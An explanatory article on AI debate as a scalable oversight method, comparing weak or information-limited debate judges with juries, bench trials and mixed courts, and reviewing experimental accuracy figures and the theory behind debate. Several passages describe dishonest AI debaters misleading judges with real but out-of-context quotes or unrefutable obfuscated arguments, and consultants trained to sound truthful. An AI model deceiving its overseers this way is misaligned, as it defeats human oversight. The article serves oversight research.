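# Weak and information-limited judges in AI debate, compared with juries and professional judges

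## What does a judge do in an AI debate, and in a trial?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks that people cannot check by themselves. A person may be unable to tell whether a complicated answer is right, but a second model that wins by finding the flaw in it can show the person that flaw.

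Courts have worked in a similar way for centuries. OpenAI's web announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. People have long disagreed about whether to trust lay jurors or a professional judge, meaning a legally trained court official, to work out what happened. In October 2026 the British government dropped a plan to remove juries from more criminal trials in England and Wales. The plan covered cases with a likely sentence of under three years, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). A professional judge will still be able to try long, technical fraud cases alone. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) gave the burden of months-long trials on jurors as the reason, not doubt about their accuracy.

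In an AI debate experiment, the judge is the person or model that reads the debate and picks an answer. Unlike courts, the researchers know which answer is right, so they can count the judge's mistakes. Whether those counts are relevant to juries and professional judges depends on how similar their jobs are to the debate judge's.

### One debate from start to finish

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge decides who won. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only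 two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind. The judge then has to settle only the last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination in the world. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment, but they also give an argument from complexity theory for why a limited judge might decide correctly.

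Most later experiments changed one step by having the researchers assign the answers, so that one debater always defends a correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this with reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories from a collection called QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the story. In each of three rounds, they wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quote that matched the text exactly as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes.

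One of these debates is about who a character called Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they prospect for uranium, find nothing and eat lunch, while in the incorrect one Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Debater A, defending the correct answer, opens with quotes about hiking, searching and sandwiches. Debater B, defending the incorrect one, quotes a long explanation of atomic piles that Eddie gives in the story. In the second round, A points out that Eddie gives it at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B replies with more of the same explanation. By the third round, B claims only that Teena is learning throughout the story, which is not quite the answer it had to defend. The human judge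 picked A with 85% confidence.

B's quotations were the dangerous part of that debate because they were real text from the wrong scene. A tool that matches strings of text cannot detect that, so catching it took an opponent who had read the story.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and let the judge ask questions, state a probability for each answer and decide when to stop. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the small penalty for continuing, a judge who says 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct, while one who says 85% scores about −0.23 if right and −2.7 if wrong. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the judge's expected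 score. The debates were short, averaging 2.7 rounds, and the judge typically saw about 3.5% of the story.

### What to compare the judge's accuracy with

Suppose a debate judge is right 80% of the time. That could be a triumph or a disappointment, depending on three other numbers.

The unaided baseline is how often the judge is right without a debater's help. A blind guess between two answers is right half the time, but a judge may already know something or may pick up a hint from how the answers are worded. The full-access ceiling is how often a judge is right when allowed to read the source text. The third number comes from consultancy.

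In a consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the debate judge may question it. The researchers give the consultant the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison with debate, also let the consultant write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of material either way. The two setups then differ mainly in whether there is an opponent. Better judging with debate would mean that having an opponent matters, while equally good judging would mean that any benefit came from listening to an informed speaker.

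Michael and colleagues deliberately had the consultant lie half the time. They wanted a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. Where the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly draws this parallel. But a real chatbot may well be right more than half the time, so consultancy understates what a person can get from a single adviser.

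Khan and colleagues measured all of these with language models as judges. The judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% after a consultancy, 76% after a debate, and 92.5% when they could read the story. Debate therefore closed 28 of the 44.5 points between baseline and ceiling, compared with six for consultancy, which has a single informed advocate.

Without a baseline, debate can look more helpful to judges than it is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tried, but they acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat. On the tasks with no hidden text, weaker judges did about as well, or nearly so, by just answering the question themselves. Leaving out the ceiling can make judges look worse than they are. The judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates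 were right 84% of the time, but the estimated ceiling was 92.5%, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were arguable or plainly wrong.

The baseline can come from the same judges who see the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, which can't be learned by comparing the averages of two separate groups. However, people who have just committed themselves to an answer may be slower to drop it.

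### Two ways of knowing less

The judge in the Teena debate had an information gap, a handicap that comes from what the judge is not allowed to see. The information gap in OpenAI's first experiment was simpler. The debaters saw a whole handwritten digit and argued over whether it was, for example, a 5 or a 6, by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, an image-recognition program, saw six pixels in all and would not have had this handicap if it had seen the whole picture.

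A judge has a capability gap when it sees the same material as the debaters but knows less or reasons less well. Irving and colleagues give the example of the board game Go. A novice has the same view of the board as the champion program AlphaZero but cannot tell a brilliant move from a poor one, however long they look. Having two strong players play on from that position might help, because even a novice can count the score at the end. The lay judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment have a capability gap too. They might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. No documents are hidden from them, but they don't know much about supersonic aircraft.

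With an information gap, researchers can measure the ceiling on the judge's accuracy by giving the judge the text. With a capability gap, the judge already has full access, so accuracy with full access is just the unaided baseline. The closest thing to a ceiling is then the stronger model's own accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debater model, answering by itself, was right on 84% of the questions without a hidden article, so a judge who always accepted its answer would still be wrong on about one in six of them.

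Trials combine the two. Jurors did not see the crime, and they may also struggle with the DNA statistics. A professional judge did not see the crime either. When people argue over whether juries or professional judges find facts better, they are therefore mostly arguing about capability, because both hear the same witnesses. (The information is not quite identical, since a professional judge often has to look at a piece of evidence in order to rule that the jury may not.)

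### Who decides the facts in court

In an American jury trial, the judge normally determines the law and the jury decides the facts (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Handbook for Trial Jurors*). Whoever decides the facts is called the fact-finder, who need not be a jury. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on lay people in court, reports that close to two-thirds of countries use lay people to decide at least some criminal cases, in several quite different arrangements.

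A jury is a group of ordinary citizens, in most places drawn at random, who reach their verdict without the professional judge. In a bench trial, a professional judge decides both the facts and the law without a jury. A mixed court puts professional judges and lay people on one panel. *The German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016) describes the typical German panel as one professional judge and two lay judges. Japan's has three professionals and six lay people, who decide by a majority that must include at least one professional. Lay and professional votes generally count equally on such panels, but Hans and colleagues cite studies in which the professionals dominate the discussion and the lay members rarely disagree with them. The verdicts of mixed courts are therefore poor evidence of what lay people would decide by themselves. Juries are also less common than their fame suggests. In England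 and Wales, magistrates, most of them lay volunteers who sit in twos and threes, handle about 98% of criminal cases.

Juries usually sit in party-led ("adversarial") trials, in which each side presents its own evidence and attacks the other's while a professional judge referees. Mixed courts usually use judge-led ("inquisitorial") procedure, in which an official investigates before the trial and compiles a file, and the presiding judge then does much of the questioning. AI debate is party-led. Consultancy superficially resembles judge-led procedure because the judge asks the questions, but the consultant has a side, while an investigating magistrate is supposed to be neutral. Michael and colleagues considered whether an AI could play the neutral magistrate, but noted that somebody would first have to train it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

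Consultancy is better compared to a hearing with only one party, and the American grand jury comes close. The Judicial Learning Center explains that grand jurors meet in private and decide whether there is enough evidence for formal charges. They normally hear the prosecutor's case with no defence lawyer to answer it. However, prosecutors choose their cases, while a consultant is assigned a side at random and may have to argue for the wrong answer.

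### What the fact-finder may use, and how sure it must be

Jurors work under restrictions that partly resemble those on a debate judge. The Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions*, which federal judges in the western United States can read out in civil cases, limit the jury to sworn testimony, admitted exhibits, facts the lawyers agree on and facts the judge tells them to accept. Jurors may not look anything up or visit the scene. What the lawyers say is not evidence. It can help jurors interpret the evidence, but jurors must rely on their own memory where it differs from a lawyer's account.

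A debate has no witnesses, so the judge must rely much more on the advocates. Verified quotes serve as exhibits, and everything else is argument. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges treat a claim as more reliable when the opponent fails to refute it, even if no quotation supports it. They offer this as an explanation of why consultants quoted more than debaters did: a consultant has no opponent whose silence could make a claim more credible, and so must rely on the text. The Ninth Circuit's jurors may also notice when a lawyer leaves a claim unanswered, but they have to find their facts in the testimony and the exhibits.

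The largest difference is the burden of proof, the rule that sets which side must prove its case and how strongly. In most civil cases, the party with the burden must persuade the jury that its claim is more likely true than not. Some civil claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, enough for a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a juror who has such a doubt must not vote to convict, according to the Superior Court of the Virgin Islands' *The trial*.

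A criminal juror must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, but a debate judge starts with no presumption for either answer and picks the likelier one. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that the defendant did it, and their remaining doubt is reasonable. As a debate judge, they should answer "guilty", and they will be right four times out of five if the 80% estimate is well calibrated. As a juror, they should vote to acquit. If the defendant did do it, a debate researcher would count the acquittal as a wrong answer even though it was the correct verdict under the court's rules. Criminal verdicts therefore can't be scored as answers to a two-way question, even in the rare case where the truth comes out later.

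The table compares the main features of the two settings. It lists exhibits as "authenticated" because a party offering an exhibit generally has to show that it is what the party claims it is.

| AI debate | Trial | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters with assigned answers | Opposing lawyers | Close in role. **Loose** in strength: the debaters are often copies of one model, while lawyers differ in skill and money |
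| Source text that the debate judge cannot read | The past events | **Loose**: researchers can reopen the text and check, but nobody can replay the events |
| Verified quotes | Authenticated exhibits | **Loose**: a verified quote has certain wording and perhaps a misleading context; an exhibit can be genuine and still contain a lie |
| Judge sees only what the debaters reveal | Jurors may not do their own research | Close |
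| Consultancy | One-sided hearing, such as a grand jury | **Loose**: chance decides the consultant's side, and a prosecutor chooses whom to charge |
| The likelier answer wins | Burden of proof | Fairly close in most civil cases, **loose** in criminal ones |
| One debate judge, usually alone | A professional judge in a bench trial, or a jury that deliberates | Close for the bench trial, **loose** for the jury |
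| Answer key | None | No counterpart |

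## Why might a judge who knows less than the advocates still find the truth?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku follows the rules, even if solving it would have taken them an hour. Debate might extend this advantage to answers that are too long or difficult to check directly. Irving and colleagues worked out the theoretical limits of this approach using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

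### How a long dispute shrinks to one step

They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If it grows with the cube, for example, a question twice as long takes eight times as long to answer. The class P contains the questions such a program can answer unaided. Given a proposed solution, the program can also settle questions in the class NP, whose correct solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. One example is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. Computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP.

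Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE, as long as both debaters play optimally. If only Alice speaks, the judge is asking whether she can say anything that proves her answer. Once Bob can reply, she needs a statement that survives every possible reply. A longer debate can be written as

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …)

where q is the question, the x's are Alice's statements, the y's are Bob's, and H is the judge's verdict. In words, there is a first statement for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a second statement for her, and so on until the judge says yes. A fixed number of turns gets the judge some way past NP. To cover all of PSPACE, the number of turns has to grow with the length of the question.

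Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. She has to split her claim in two, so she says there are 11 in the lower half and 8 in the upper half. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 7, so he challenges the 8. Alice splits it into 4 between 33 and 48 and 4 between 49 and 64, and Bob challenges the second 4, which should be 3. After four more rounds, Alice is left defending the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and gives Bob the win. The judge only had to add some pairs of numbers and test one small number. Counting the primes up to a billion would take only about 30 rounds.

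This required Bob to know the true count in each half and the judge to do the final arithmetic correctly. It also helped that neither debater could mislead the judge about whether 51 is prime. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

Unlike a court, the judge must also rule against a debater who loses a single point. Without this rule, Alice could surround a false count with true ones and still win after her opponent exposed it. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find the rule unintuitive and keep believing a debater's most persuasive point after the opponent has refuted a weaker one. Some arguments also build a strong case from many weak pieces of evidence. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point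 only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

### Advocates who can hide evidence but not invent it

In most real disputes, the advocates control what the judge sees. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied what a decision-maker can learn from people who know the facts and want a particular decision. In their model, these people can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it.

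A sceptical enough judge may need only one advocate. If the judge assumes that whatever the advocate holds back is damaging, the advocate gains nothing by hiding it. But the judge then has to know what the advocate could have shown and what the advocate wants. Competition can make this knowledge unnecessary. When two advocates want opposite decisions, each has a reason to produce what the other hides, so even a trusting judge ends up seeing all the evidence.

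Six of the ten equally important documents in a dispute might favour the plaintiff and four the defendant. If both sides search equally well and show only what helps them, the judge sees six documents against four. A judge who merely counts them gets the right answer without knowing anything about the subject or considering either side's motives. If only one side appears, the same judge picks that side, whether the count is six to nothing for the plaintiff or four to nothing for the defendant. The judge also has no idea that the case was close. A sceptical judge who knows that there are ten documents can do better, because an advocate who shows only four must be hiding six, but a judge will rarely know the total.

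Even with two opposing sides, a judge can reach the wrong answer if one side is worse at searching for evidence. Suppose six documents support the plaintiff and four support the defendant, but the plaintiff's lawyers find only three of theirs while the defendant's lawyers find all four. A judge who goes by the count would then wrongly rule for the defendant. Nothing in the courtroom would alert the judge to the mistake, because every document is genuine and both sides did their best to win.

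A judge who merely counts is similar to the jury in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996), a model of civil trials. Both sides pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury a selection of it. The jury is biased before the trial starts and naively treats the selection as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence. One explanation is that favourable evidence is cheaper to find for the side that has more of it, so the amount each side produces is informative even though each selection is slanted. That reasoning fails when evidence is cheap for one side only because it has better lawyers.

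The condition that both sides produce evidence can also fail, since a party may decide that its evidence isn't worth producing. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) includes a model in which disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, and each party discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. Adding a party can then leave the decision-maker worse off.

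Fabrication is a more basic problem. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can always choose correctly by relying on well-informed rivals if the downsides of misreporting are prohibitive, but that they are often tolerable. Verified quotes rule out invented passages, though not misleading ones like those in the Teena debate. Some questions also leave the judge with nothing to check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

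### Would the judge do better to investigate?

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that trials waste effort on misleading the court, and he preferred the judge-led procedure of continental Europe. Zywicki explains Tullock's arithmetic in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Suppose each side in an American trial provides 45% of the resources and the government provides the other 10%. Only 55% of the effort then goes toward reaching the correct result, because the side that deserves to lose spends its share on obscuring the truth. If the government instead provides 90% and each side 5%, that figure rises to 95%. Tullock admitted that he had no real data to support his belief that European courts make fewer mistakes.

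The percentages are invented, but the argument has a bigger problem. Tullock would count the defendant's four documents in the earlier example as an attempt to mislead, but they are part of the evidence about which side deserves to lose, and nobody knows that at the start. Zywicki adds that somebody has to discover the truth before a court can recognise it. Lawyers have strong incentives to search, while an investigating judge may stop too early, which is hard for anyone else to notice.

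Formal models reach different conclusions. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that hearing from both parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither approach always wins. Their party-led court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while their judge-led court averages the evidence. The parties have better information, but the investigating judge is assumed to be neutral.

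Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, also compared the two procedures in a series of economic experiments over several years, measuring how often hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were. Judge-led procedure did better when the parties' information was "private", and party-led procedure did better when it was "correlated". Zywicki, discussing these experiments, says the important factors are how unevenly the parties hold the relevant information and whether one has some sense of what the other knows. This would explain the result, because an opponent who suspects what you are hiding knows what to ask about, while one who has no idea can't help the judge much.

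If that explanation is right, AI debates about a hidden story are unusually favourable, because both debaters have read the same text. A trial in which only the defendant knows where they were that night is closer to the case where one side has private information. However, Zywicki cites 1973 experiments by Lind, Thibaut and Walker as showing that party-led procedure is especially good at uncovering private information. In the same experiments, lawyers with a weak case worked harder than investigating judges. Zywicki warns that the additional facts may not change the verdict, in which case the work was wasted.

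Shin predicted that when the decisive fact never comes out, decision-makers under the two procedures would react in systematically different ways. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that people did not reason as Shin's theory supposed. Those in the party-led procedure were more inclined to split the money equally. A debate judge who has to pick one of two answers can't do that, although one who reports probabilities can say 50%.

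### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

Bob won the dispute about primes because he knew the correct count in every half. If he were sure the total was wrong but couldn't tell where the error was, he would have to guess which half to challenge in each round. If Alice's only error is at 51, his chance of reaching it is one in 64. With a billion numbers, it is about one in a billion.

In 2020, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which one debater can easily produce a long, dishonest argument that an equally capable opponent can't feasibly refute. The opponent can honestly say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Dishonest debaters can therefore win if the judge accepts long arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, but honest debaters lose with true arguments if the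 judge rejects them. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed different rules, called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she doesn't know where the mistake is either, she will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

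But suppose Alice's argument has a thousand steps, all of which must be correct. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true. If he gives each step 100%, the conclusion is certain. The outcome therefore depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point per step, which nobody can estimate reliably. The protocol's guarantee applies only to questions that Alice can break down so that small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out two more limitations in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The guarantee holds on average across many questions rather than for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does.

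Their own protocol removes these two limitations but keeps the stability condition. In their example, Alice argues that a claim is true because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose she says this of 66 out of 99 papers. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her, without knowing which papers are bad. If she counts only 50 of the 99, a single error would change the result, and a random pick may have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. In that case, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

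Each paper may itself need a further debate, and the chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. With three levels of two-thirds majorities like the first one, that chance is at least one in 64, so repeating the process about 190 times would catch a lie roughly 95% of the time. Checking everything would instead mean examining 99 × 99 × 99 claims, or about 970,000.

But Alice also loses if she honestly has 50 good papers out of 99. The same problem affects a long proof in which every step is essential. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can question the judge but can't examine the judge's reasoning.

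### How much the judge must check, and what the debaters learn

The judge's own workload is a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect, which it calls debate query complexity. It uses a technique called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then reads Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

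They also proved that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. A judge may therefore need to read very little of a debate, however long it is. But the debaters in this proof are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the mistake, and the result doesn't address the problem of obfuscated arguments.

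It also means that a correct verdict can depend on the judge getting one small judgement right. Irving and colleagues were concerned about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues argue that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and that experiments have to establish whether people are above it. If not, possible remedies include choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote.

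Mistakes by the judge do more damage when the debaters are learning from the verdicts. The PSPACE theorem shows that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who face one question after another, see only the judge's verdicts, and never learn the true answers.

In one of their examples, the same question comes up every round and Alice has two possible arguments. One leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says, and the other leads the judge to whichever answer Bob's reply favours. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If Bob's reply then favours her answer, she wins, has no reason to change anything, and stays wrong forever. Bob has no reason to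 stop her if he cares only about his worst-case losses, because in the worst case he loses every round anyway. Scoring him only on the debates he could have won fixes this example, and Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

The better scoring doesn't fix every case. In another example, opposing debaters can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Cooperating here means that Bob raises objections to help the judge reach the right answer rather than to beat Alice.

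A judge's wrong verdicts can greatly hinder learning, even when the debaters cooperate. In standard models of learning from a stream of examples, *k* wrong labels eventually cause little more than *k* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the most mistakes that the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, and real training may go better. But Michael and colleagues' human debates showed that wrong verdicts are not rare.

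## How accurate are judges who cannot see the source text?

Most experiments that hid the source text from the judge date from 2018 to 2024 and used people or models that today's models have surpassed, so their accuracy figures do not estimate what debate can do now.

### A judge that saw a handful of pixels

In a 2018 image test that used no language, Irving and colleagues trained an image-recognition program to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels of the pen stroke. The program identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% from four. Two debaters who could see the whole digit then chose the pixels instead. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The program, acting as judge, picked whichever of the two digits better fit the revealed pixels.

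These debaters had a large advantage over any human advocate because, before each move, they tested thousands of continuations on the judge itself. The liar could also try all nine false digits for each image, and won if any one succeeded. The honest debater still won on 88.9% of images when the judge saw six pixels and 85.2% when it saw four.

When the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance and could win with any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Many of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The honest debater therefore couldn't refute an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

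Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel. If Alice lied about the colour of a pixel, Bob could reveal it and win, so if he didn't, that suggested she was telling the truth. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they ran no formal test. In both games, debaters could choose to reveal a misleading pixel, but they couldn't fake the pixel they revealed.

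### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The first results with written arguments were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always look at the story. In some rounds they also saw both sides' excerpts, and in others they saw the excerpts and the arguments.

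Excerpts made workers more accurate, but adding arguments did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had passed two tests of how tempting it was. On those questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts added, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed had stopped using the arguments because they distrusted them. Every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the side it supported, although the correct arguments were no longer than the incorrect ones.

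In that experiment, neither writer had replied to the other, though replying is arguably the whole point of a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. They tested 32 judges in a pilot, kept the more accurate half, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts alone, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% once they had read the replies. They could also decline to answer, and they answered wrongly 17.1% of the time without arguments and 20.4% with the opening ones.

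None of these differences was statistically significant. They also disappeared when the researchers changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only for judges who were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers then made up 13.7% of the total without arguments and 13.3% with them. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies at more than 7 out of 10 on average.

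Both experiments are weak evidence about judges who cannot see the source. The judges in them were short of time, but they had the story open and could click on an excerpt to go to the right page. The comparison group also had the excerpts that both sides had picked. The experiments therefore tested whether an advocate's commentary adds anything once the judge has the best passages from each side, and apparently it did not.

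### Hiding the story

In a 2023 study, Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% of the time after a consultancy. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate and consultancy led to equally accurate judgments.

The researchers did not separately measure how accurate judges were without debate or consultancy. But in 91% of cases, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so 50% is a reasonable baseline for accuracy. Debate closed about 80% of the gap between that baseline and the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, and consultancy closed about 56%.

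Debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right 78% of the time after debates between two copies of GPT-4 and 80% of the time after GPT-4 consultancies. The model was bad at finding evidence. It quoted about 127 characters of new text per round of debate, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of cases. Judges did well after GPT-4 consultancies because the consultant was weak, so the result gives little reason to rely on consultancy with a better model.

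The comparison has some limitations. Data collection ran from February to August, but the researchers added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and six of them belonged to the research team. Accuracy also varied a lot between judges. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

Many of the mistakes looked avoidable. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46% of them, the honest debater had left out important evidence from the story.

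### Khan and colleagues' larger test

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from using models as debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second model that had not read the story chose the draft most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with ample time had answered correctly and that more than half of the readers given only 45 seconds had got wrong. They capped both debate and consultancy transcripts at 900 words.

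The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a trial period. They selected people who tended to agree with the other judges and wrote good explanations, without checking who was right most often. This was sensible, because anyone using debate on questions without known answers would have to select judges the same way. The results therefore describe screened and practised judges, who may be better than a random group of adults. The 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions in the final test.

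Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Model judges were less accurate, at 48%, 54% and 76%, but their accuracy was 22 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with ten points for people.

Judges also made mistakes for different reasons in consultancies and debates. In consultancies, they usually reached the wrong verdict (74% of cases) because they couldn't get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its own answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there isn't any. In debates, the usual reason (67%) was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, so a better debater might have prevented the error.

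### How much of the gap did debate close?

The share of the gap closed is

(accuracy with debate − unaided baseline) / (full-access ceiling − unaided baseline).

For model judges this is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%. Khan and colleagues calculated about 60% themselves on a larger set of 400 questions.

People with full access to the text were right 89% of the time. By the same formula, debate seems to have closed (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or 97%, of the gap for human judges. That would mean people who hear a debate judge almost as accurately as people who read the story.

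But the 89% comes from different readers answering a different set of questions. The QuALITY paper reported it as the accuracy on its hard questions in general, and Khan and colleagues then removed every question that any unhurried reader had got wrong. People reading the stories should do better on the remaining questions, and Khan and colleagues call 89% a lower bound. The 60% baseline also comes from a separate experiment, which had 24 questions. The table shows how much the answer depends on the ceiling.

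| Judges | Full-access ceiling | Gap closed by consultancy | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.5%, measured | 13% | 62% |
| People | 89%, from the wider set of hard questions | 62% | 97% |
| People | 92.5%, estimated for similarly filtered questions | 55% | 86% |
| People | 100%, the highest possible | 45% | 70% |

The third row uses the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated for their own debates, which is probably the most realistic of the three for people. Debate closed most of the gap in every row, which supports the main finding but not the claim that debate closed nearly all of the gap.

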